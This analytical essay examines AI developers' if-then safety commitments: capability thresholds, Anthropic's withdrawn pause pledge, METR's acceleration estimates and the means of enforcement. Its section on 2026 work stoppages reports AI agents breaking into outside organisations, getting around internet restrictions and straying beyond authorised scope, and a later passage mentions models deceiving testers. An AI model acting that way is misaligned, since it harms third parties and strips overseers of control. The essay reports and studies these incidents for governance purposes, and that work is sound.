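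Suppose the planner had set the dangerous level at 12 hours. With a seven-month doubling time and the same nine and three months as before, the threshold would have been about 220 minutes, which GPT-5 nearly reached. A developer that started work on the safeguard when GPT-5 came out would have finished in May 2026, three months after Opus 4.6 came out. The developer would have been late because its doubling time was wrong, even though it applied the formula correctly.

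The two measurements aren't fully comparable, because METR revised its method between them. Its larger task suite of January 2026 raised GPT-5's figure from 137 minutes to 214. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's earlier figure as 4 hours 49 minutes, which the larger suite raised only to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20 percent. The 214 minutes predates that correction. If GPT-5's figure should also be 20 percent lower, the planner would have expected a 12-hour horizon in October 2026, which makes the assumption look even worse.

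The uncertainty in the newer figure is a bigger problem. The 207-day trend predicted about six and a half hours for February. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly twice that, but its range of 5 to 66 hours includes the predicted value. The trend had fitted Opus 4.5 almost perfectly, predicting a little over five hours for its release in November 2025. A forecaster could sensibly have waited for a third model, but a developer whose safeguards were already going to be three months late had no time to wait until it was sure.

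### How sure to be before acting

Suppose an action costs C, whether or not it turns out to be necessary. If the assumption is false and nobody acts, the loss is L. Acting averts a share e of that loss. If p is the probability that the assumption is false, then acting costs C + p(1 − e)L on average, and doing nothing costs pL. Acting is cheaper when

p > C/(eL)

If C is 1, L is 50 and e is 0.4, the threshold is 5 percent, so the planner should act while still almost 95 percent sure that the assumption holds. People similarly insure their houses even though the probability of a fire is much lower than 5 percent.

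The required probability depends on the action. A pause that cost five times as much and averted the same share of the loss would need 25 percent. Extra testing that cost a tenth as much and averted a tenth of the loss would need 2 percent. One indicator can therefore have several thresholds, with the lowest triggering the cheapest action.

People who disagree about when to act often disagree about L or e. Someone who thinks the possible loss is human extinction and puts L at 50,000 would act at a probability of 0.005 percent. If a pause would merely hand the lead to a less careful rival, as others believe, e may be zero or negative, and no probability is high enough to justify acting. The formula can't settle these disagreements. It also compares acting now only with never acting, which leaves out the option of waiting. Waiting may be the best choice if a much better test is due next month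 and the safeguard could still be ready in time.

To use the formula, a planner has to turn an alarm into a probability, which is a job for Bayes' rule. Imagine that there is a 2 percent chance in any quarter that the assumption has failed. The indicator crosses its threshold 80 percent of the time when the assumption has failed and 10 percent of the time when it hasn't. In 1,000 such quarters:

| | Quarters | Alarms |
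|---|---|---|
| Assumption has failed | 20 | 16 |
| Assumption holds | 980 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 114 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 percent, are genuine. The planner should still act on every alarm, because 14 percent is well above the 5 percent threshold. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.5 percent and the planner can carry on. The expensive pause would need a second alarm. If an independent indicator of the same quality also fires, the probability rises to 57 percent.

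Planners should judge a lower threshold by the alarms it adds. Suppose lowering the threshold further would catch 95 percent of failures but also trigger alarms in 30 percent of ordinary quarters. It would produce 313 alarms, of which 19, or 6 percent, would be genuine, just above the required 5 percent. But compared with the higher threshold, it would add 199 alarms, of which only three, or 1.5 percent, would be genuine, so the change isn't worth making.

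Nobody knows how reliably triggers detect failures of the most important assumptions, because those assumptions haven't failed often enough to measure it. Developers can estimate some detection rates by planting faults, as in the code-review example. Before a trigger goes live, they should also publish the false-alarm rate they expect. Otherwise, staff will probably take the third false alarm as proof that the trigger is broken, when it is working as designed.

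### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has worded its threshold for automated AI R&D (AI systems doing the research and engineering behind better AI systems) in four main ways since March 2025, which shows how hard it is to put such a threshold into words.

| Version | Criterion | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: AI can fully automate entry-level AI research work, or can dramatically accelerate effective scaling | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
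| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could fit two years of earlier progress into one | Part of a rewrite that relies on arguments instead of fixed tests |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | Readers could take the February wording in two ways |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and further acceleration must be likely | Steady or slowing progress shouldn't count |

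The test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress, but that readers could also take the phrase to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The two can differ a great deal, since researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

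In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for an effective gain of ninefold. A year at double that rate would bring two ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total.

The July change deals with a subtler case. Suppose AI capabilities would improve by 5 points a year on some index without AI's help, because researchers have used up the easy ideas, but improve by 10 with it. The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much was 8. This meets the test under the April wording, because 10 is double 5, but not under the July wording, which requires 16, double the earlier rate. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and in this case AI is mostly making up for a slowdown.

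The reasoning is sound for a threshold about runaway progress. But both July changes make the threshold harder to reach, and the second requires a trend that "seems likely" to lead to more acceleration, rather than one that "could". The changes also leave out a danger that the April wording covered. When AI contributes half of all progress, people may already understand much less of the work, whether or not total progress is speeding up. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a change like this fixes a flaw in the threshold or is a way to avoid reaching it, which is a good reason to schedule such changes in advance.

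### METR's report and the doubling test

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is directly relevant to this test. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied its data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

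That is very close to two years of progress in one, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

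The baseline is uncertain too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But if AI was already helping before October 2025, a comparison with that period understates its effect.

Anthropic's test also depends on the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that of the extra 0.9, AI contributed about 0.7. Without AI, progress would then have run at about 1.2 times the old rate, and 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. On this rough reading, Anthropic had not yet observed a doubling. The 80 percent is itself very uncertain, though, and AI's earlier help would push the 1.6 up. (METR gave almost no weight to informal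 polls in which staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, since quick answers about individual work reveal little about the whole company.)

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private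 report.

Experts who had the evidence disagreed about what it meant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read the November report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company now appeared to have crossed it. An estimate of 1.97 with a plausible error of several tenths can't show whether a threshold of exactly 2 has been crossed.

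Anthropic's redactions leave outsiders with even less information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check in his reply, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and could help other developers go faster, and he promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy.

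Anthropic announced on November 10, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that this model hadn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

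Counting expectations is a sensible way to gain warning time, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that produced it. In October, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. But outsiders can't check a company's expectations. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and the redactions kept METR from describing the company's forecasts for future models.

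### Acting when nobody can rule it out

Developers sometimes act once their tests can no longer rule out a capability, rather than waiting for tests to confirm it. OpenAI did this twice in 2026 with its levels for hacking ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. A model at the Critical level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. On August 7 it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, and on September 1 it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI therefore had stricter controls in place 25 days earlier than if it had waited for confirmation.

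If a developer can't rule something out, it thinks the probability is above some small threshold, which should be C/(eL). With the numbers used earlier, that threshold is 5 percent, so OpenAI would have to be at least 95 percent sure that a model was below Critical before treating it as such. OpenAI hasn't stated its threshold, and one company might use "can't rule out" for a probability of 1 percent and another for 30 percent.

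This rule improves the incentive to test. With an ordinary threshold, a developer that does little testing will find few problems and can carry on. If uncertainty also activates the trigger, the developer has to test well to avoid it, as long as someone else decides whether the tests were good enough.

The drawback is that the trigger may eventually fire all the time. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the entry-level research threshold in its policy, but warned that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it liked. By then it had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. A developer can do this every time because a report takes relatively little work,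 but it couldn't pause development every time.

If Anthropic had applied the precautionary rule to its doubling test, it would have had to act in August, when it said in a private report that a factor above 2 was plausible. That was about three months before the filing, and at the recent pace, time horizons nearly double in three months.

### Numbers and arguments

A precise threshold lets outsiders see when a developer has crossed it, but it goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's wording of February 2026, for example, lasted 37 days. The company's first policy automatically required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own, which Anthropic tested with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A year later, the company decided that capabilities at that level didn't justify the safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further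 evaluation. Keeping the original commitment would have forced it to add protections it no longer thought necessary.

Under Anthropic's current policy, the developer instead makes a strong argument that the risk is low, using the best evidence available at the time. This approach copes much better with new tests and unexpected dangers, but Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the policy depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company judges its own arguments and can rewrite the policy whenever it likes.

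So far, the argued cases have been weaker than Anthropic thought. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey about model use, which METR considered poor evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also depended heavily on evidence the public couldn't see. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR complained that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

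METR caught these faults, so review by outsiders with access works to some extent. But the review was slow. METR published its verdict on the August report on November 5, five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

A better arrangement would use a number to decide when somebody must produce an argument. Anthropic's policy allows for this, since it suggests adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that call for milder protections. One such threshold might be crossed when the company's index grows at 1.5 times its earlier rate. Anthropic would then have 30 days to argue to an evaluator with full access that it hadn't met the doubling test. If the evaluator rejected the argument, or the 30 days ran out, Anthropic would have to act as though it had met the test.

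According to Zvi, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report. The trigger would therefore have fired in late September, and the case would have been due in late October, before the filing and before METR had published anything. Responding to a false alarm would have taken a few people at Anthropic a month, which is little enough work to justify acting on a small probability. The evaluator would probably need to replace the 1.5 figure within a year or so, but could do that without renegotiating what Anthropic had promised to do.

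## Making the promised action happen

An evaluator can establish that a developer has crossed a threshold, but the developer still has to do what it promised. Suppose a company promises to pause for three months if its safeguards fall behind, and a pause would cost $3 billion. If the company sees a 10 percent chance of ever having to pause, the promise has an expected cost of $300 million, and the company can immediately use it to recruit safety researchers and reassure regulators. By the time the trigger fires, the researchers have joined, a rival may be weeks away from a better model, and pausing would cost the full $3 billion. The figures are invented, but costly promises about the future often work this way.

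The company usually also decides whether the trigger has fired. When a result is ambiguous, its staff can avoid the promised action without lying, by running another test or looking for faults in the last one, and they may have a good reason each time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers whom Zvi quotes, claims that AI companies, with one exception, abandon demanding safety promises as soon as they have to keep them. That is too sweeping, because Anthropic kept a fairly demanding promise in May 2025, though it gave up its best-known one nine months later.

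### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. The company pledged to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to put the matching safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pledge to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

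Anthropic also described what it would do when a test suggested that a model was close to the next level. If the stricter safeguards were ready, it would switch them on and continue. If they weren't, it would stop training and study the model. It could resume once the safeguards were in place, or once it had concluded that the test was too cautious and written a new one. If the model had already passed the level during training, staff would immediately lock down its weights, and senior managers would meet to decide whether to delete them.

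This action was unusually detailed for a voluntary policy. Its weakness was that the company that stood to lose from a pause also judged whether the test had been too cautious.

The policy did produce action in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people build chemical or biological weapons. The company had its ASL-3 safeguards ready and activated them, so it didn't need to pause. Karnofsky (2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) believes that without the policy, the company wouldn't have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Teams with different managers and priorities had to build filters into the products, deal with false alarms and rule on customers' requests for exemptions. The policy made it clear to all of them that jailbreak resistance was a company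 goal. Karnofsky isn't sure that the goal deserved so much effort.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Karnofsky, who also wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. He explains that the next levels were far harder to reach than ASL-3, and that people generally took them to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without a pause, potentially of years, or restrictions that would slow the company about as much.

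Anthropic removed the pledge on February 24, 2026, and gave three public reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only a weak case for asking other developers to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down while others carried on, less responsible developers could take the lead. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

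A trigger can also create pressure to deny that it has been met. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Outsiders can't easily check whether the calls were reasonable, because a biased decision about an ambiguous test looks much like an honest one.

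Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone. After activating ASL-3, Anthropic spent more than nine months looking for compelling evidence that the risk was high and found none. A company may therefore lose confidence that its models are safe long before it can convince others that they are dangerous. If it paused during that period, Karnofsky expects it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

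This is a good argument against pausing for years at the first sign of trouble, but it is less persuasive against short pauses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of a six-week delay in November 2026.

Karnofsky accepts that pausing unilaterally could be right in some future circumstances, and has written a private document describing them. He has very low confidence that he could define them well enough for a commitment. But outsiders can't use a private document as a trigger, because they can't tell when its conditions have been met.

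### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The text of the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to change its commitments with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors. It also allowed Anthropic to loosen them substantially in an extreme emergency, and later versions contained a broader escape clause. Defenders of the change can therefore argue that the pledge was never unconditional.

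Anthropic employees often made the policy sound firmer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and pointed to the bold text. He now says he was describing what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

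In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commenter aysja called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, conceded to other critics that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment and said he was among those responsible.

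The critics have the stronger argument. In 2023, Anthropic also wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a level or modifying its tests, and removing the pause is hard to describe as incremental. But that doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic should have kept its promise. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he still wants people to hold the company accountable.

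The timing did avoidable damage. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025. That May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company announced the removal on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no notice of a change that insiders had been discussing for over a year.

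A developer could address this by promising to publish any change that weakens a promised action six months before it takes effect. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have dropped the pledge, but employees, investors and legislators would have had until August 2026 to respond.

### Candour or a promise nobody would keep

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first and then came round to most of it. They write for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, and see three things Anthropic could have done:

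- It could have kept the pledge and really paused, which in its own view would have cost it its ability to do safety research.
- It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause when the time came. This would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.
- It could have dropped the pledge, explained why and offered something else.

They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to others, and they don't expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway. They worry less about this than others do because they never thought a pause was likely.

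All three options leave Anthropic to decide whether it has crossed the threshold. The company could also have kept a smaller version of the pledge, such as a six-week pause, and let an outside evaluator decide when it was due. A shorter pause would have cost the company less, and the evaluator wouldn't have had lost revenue to worry about.

Anthropic replaced the pledge mostly with duties to plan and report. It promised to keep its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors did, and turned many of its stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk.

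Karnofsky thinks these goals will motivate people better than the old requirements did, because staff can achieve them, and missing one would embarrass the company and show up in performance reviews. Anthropic finished one goal almost three months early. Karnofsky concedes that the goals' flexibility would also let a company do nothing. Chris Painter of METR worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly without any single moment that causes alarm.

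On November 10, eight and a half months after removing the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic had specifically committed to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap at that threshold. The old policy had a similarly defined threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Karnofsky, reaching it would have required Anthropic either to have protection against state-backed thieves or to pause or slow down unilaterally.

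Anthropic declared the threshold crossed even though METR's evidence was ambiguous, which is what Karnofsky would expect once a declaration no longer carried a severe penalty. Critics can reply that Anthropic removed the penalty shortly before it would have applied. The evidence fits both accounts. Under either one, people will avoid declaring a threshold crossed if the action it triggers is too severe, and the declaration will change little if the action is too mild.

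### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's best-known broken promise didn't depend on a threshold. In July 2023, it set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

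The evidence suggests that OpenAI didn't provide the compute it had promised. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes been struggling for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI hadn't published figures showing how much compute the team actually received.

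Even with figures, people could have argued about whether OpenAI had broken its promise. If OpenAI had spread the 20 percent evenly over 48 months, the team should have used about 4 percent of the 2023 total by May 2024. If OpenAI planned to provide most of it in the last year, it might have owed the team almost nothing by then. The promise also covered a fixed quantity, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the whole pledge would equal only 2 percent of the new total.

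Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. Such a commitment should be more specific and easier to check than OpenAI's promise was. If OpenAI had promised a number of chip-hours for each quarter and had an outside auditor publish how many the team received, the public would have known about the first missed quarter long before the team broke up.

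### What stopped work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. The table groups by cause the main holds that the companies disclosed or the press reported. The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, reports by Axios and Reuters, and Anthropic's post of August 31. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about the shelved release.

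| When | Company | What it held back | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy, for two weeks | Incident: its agents' attack in July |
| August 7 | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | Threshold set in advance: it couldn't rule out the Critical level for hacking |
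| Until August 28 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Unclear: both the attack and the Astra warning came before it |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Apparently an incident: its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
| September | OpenAI | All other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Incident: an agent got around internet restrictions |
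| Reported September 28 | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Test result: the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |

(The Associated Press links the September pause to agents that had probed government websites over the summer, which would also make it a response to incidents.)

Only one of the six holds clearly resulted from a threshold set in advance, and that hold covered only work that didn't meet the new controls. Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading company would stop or slow significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The table contains little evidence that he was wrong.

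Incidents probably got a response because other people could see them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI couldn't order more tests to decide whether the attack had happened. Crossing a capability threshold is rarely such a clear event, and a company can usually keep the evidence to itself.

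Six holds at two companies are too few to show how well triggers work in general. The count may also understate how well they work, because a trigger that makes a company prepare in time makes a pause unnecessary. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in 2025 wouldn't appear in a table like this, although the policy worked as intended. But relying on incidents means acting after something has gone wrong. That was tolerable in 2026, when the damage was limited, but might not be with much more capable agents.

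Developers could treat certain incidents as triggers. For example, a company could promise that if an agent reaches an outside system without permission, all agents with the same access will stop within 24 hours and stay stopped until an outside evaluator has reviewed the fix. The company would probably want to do something similar anyway, so the promise would be fairly easy to keep.

### Triggers that people would have written in 2020

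Some people argue that the important triggers have already fired. An if-then commitment written in 2020 might well have required developers to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers have since seen models do such things in tests, so proponents of this view think developers should pause as though they had made that commitment, until safety researchers at least agree on which protections are necessary and developers have put them in place. In their view, it doesn't matter much whether a model has definitely met the old condition, because a pause is for systems that look potentially dangerous.

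The argument helps people notice gradual change. Someone who sees slightly worse behaviour every few months may never find a good moment to object, while a person from 2020 might be shocked by how much has changed overall. It also helps people notice the habit of deciding that a threshold was too low only after a model has reached it.

But nobody in 2020 wrote this particular trigger, so the person making the argument can choose it with today's models in mind. Some fears from around that time turned out to be excessive. In 2019 OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than today's free chatbots, and delayed its full release for about nine months. People in 2020 also knew less about which behaviour would be dangerous. It is worrying if a model deceives its testers in a contrived exercise, but the model may do much less harm than people in 2020 would have imagined.

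Real documents from the past are better evidence than imagined ones. In 2023 Anthropic published an early guess at what would define ASL-4. One possible criterion was that a model's weights would massively boost a malicious AI development programme. The safeguards for such a model might include security that made theft prohibitively costly even for a state with help from many employees, and a positive case that the model wouldn't strategically undermine safety measures.

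If AI is causing much of the acceleration that Anthropic announced in November, a stolen model would probably speed up anyone's programme a lot. So the criterion from 2023 has arguably been met, or soon will be, while Anthropic still firmly promises only ASL-3 security. Anthropic did warn that its guess would probably change a lot, which weakens any charge of bad faith, but it should still explain which part of the guess was wrong.

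### Who can make the action happen

Several measures can make it harder for a developer to ignore its own trigger. They differ mainly in who can find out whether the developer acted.

| Means | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | The board, and staff who know what was promised |
| Board approval | Directors and trustees; the public sees only what they publish |
| Embedded outside evaluators | The evaluators, and the public if they can publish freely |
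| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency services office and attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state oversight office and the attorney general |
| The EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office |

The simplest way to make a promised action happen is to name someone responsible for deciding on it. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023, who originally had to report to the board and the trustees every quarter and point out any failures. Employees can also report suspected violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. However, the officer has a conflict of interest, because the company that employs them would bear the financial cost of a pause.

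*Board approval* moves the decision to people who are less involved in daily work. It didn't protect the pause pledge, because the board gave the approval needed to change the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened the position of the trustees, who can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewer, and receive regular briefings. Zvi sees little reason to have much confidence in the trust, given its composition and Anthropic's past actions.

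*Embedded evaluators* work inside a company and can see whether it has done what it promised. Anthropic committed to having them in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Karnofsky explains why companies hesitate. Evaluators see highly sensitive information, and a company would struggle to publicly rebut an unfair verdict without revealing more of it. Impartial evaluators are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that would do the work. These difficulties are mostly reasons to have someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluators.

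A law can impose a penalty that the company doesn't set. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report serious incidents and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. California may therefore be unable to enforce the promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

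New York's RAISE Act is similar. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state can order a pause simply because a model has reached a dangerous capability.

The EU code of practice comes closest to an if-then commitment. Developers who sign it agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, and to proceed with a model only if its risks stay within those limits. Signing is voluntary, and signatories choose many of the criteria themselves. But the EU's AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's relevant duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

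A fine is more likely to deter a company from breaking its promise to pause if it is large relative to the cost of pausing. For the company facing a $3 billion pause, a $1 million fine for carrying on would be about 0.03 percent of the pause's cost. If its annual revenue were $50 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, which is enough to affect the decision but only half the cost of the pause. The state laws are more likely to work through publicity and employees who report violations than through their fines.

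Anthropic has now called for federal pauses in AI training, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

Until such a law exists, developers could combine the other means. An embedded evaluator with no revenue at stake would declare the threshold crossed, and the action would start automatically within seven days. The board could cancel it only by a recorded vote, with the directors' names and reasons published within another seven days. This would answer much of Karnofsky's objection to rigid commitments, because the company could still drop an action that had become harmful or pointless. Directors under competitive pressure might cancel the action every time, but they would have to do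 so publicly, after the evaluator had declared the threshold crossed.

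## Triggers that depend on competitors

Directors who cancel a promised pause will probably give competition as their reason. In its current policy, Anthropic gives the same reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest standards alone. It argues that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while others carry on with weak ones, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

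Developers have written conditions about rivals into their promises since 2018. Some of these conditions release a company from a promise when its rivals are careless, while others bind the company when its rivals are careful or far behind.

### When pausing alone backfires

Suppose a careful company and a less careful rival are both close to building a very powerful system. To use invented numbers, say the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful company builds it first and 20 percent if the rival does. A pause would let the careful company cut its own figure to 5 percent, but would make the rival more likely to be first.

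| What happens | Chance the rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 30% | 13% |
| Pause, and the rival gains a little | 50% | 12.5% |
| Pause, and the rival gains a lot | 60% | 14% |
| Pause, the rival gains a lot, but it also cuts its own risk to 15% | 60% | 11% |

In this example, a pause backfires only if it raises the rival's chance of being first above 53 percent and the rival stays as careless as before. If the rival were as careful as the company, with the same 10 percent risk, pausing could never make things worse, however far ahead the rival got. So the argument holds only if rivals are considerably more dangerous than the company and the pause is long enough to change who is first.

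The example leaves out the safety research a company might have to give up if it fell behind, a loss that counts against pausing. It also leaves out anything governments might do with the extra time.

### What has happened so far

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back some training. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept releasing advanced models despite the public calls to slow down.

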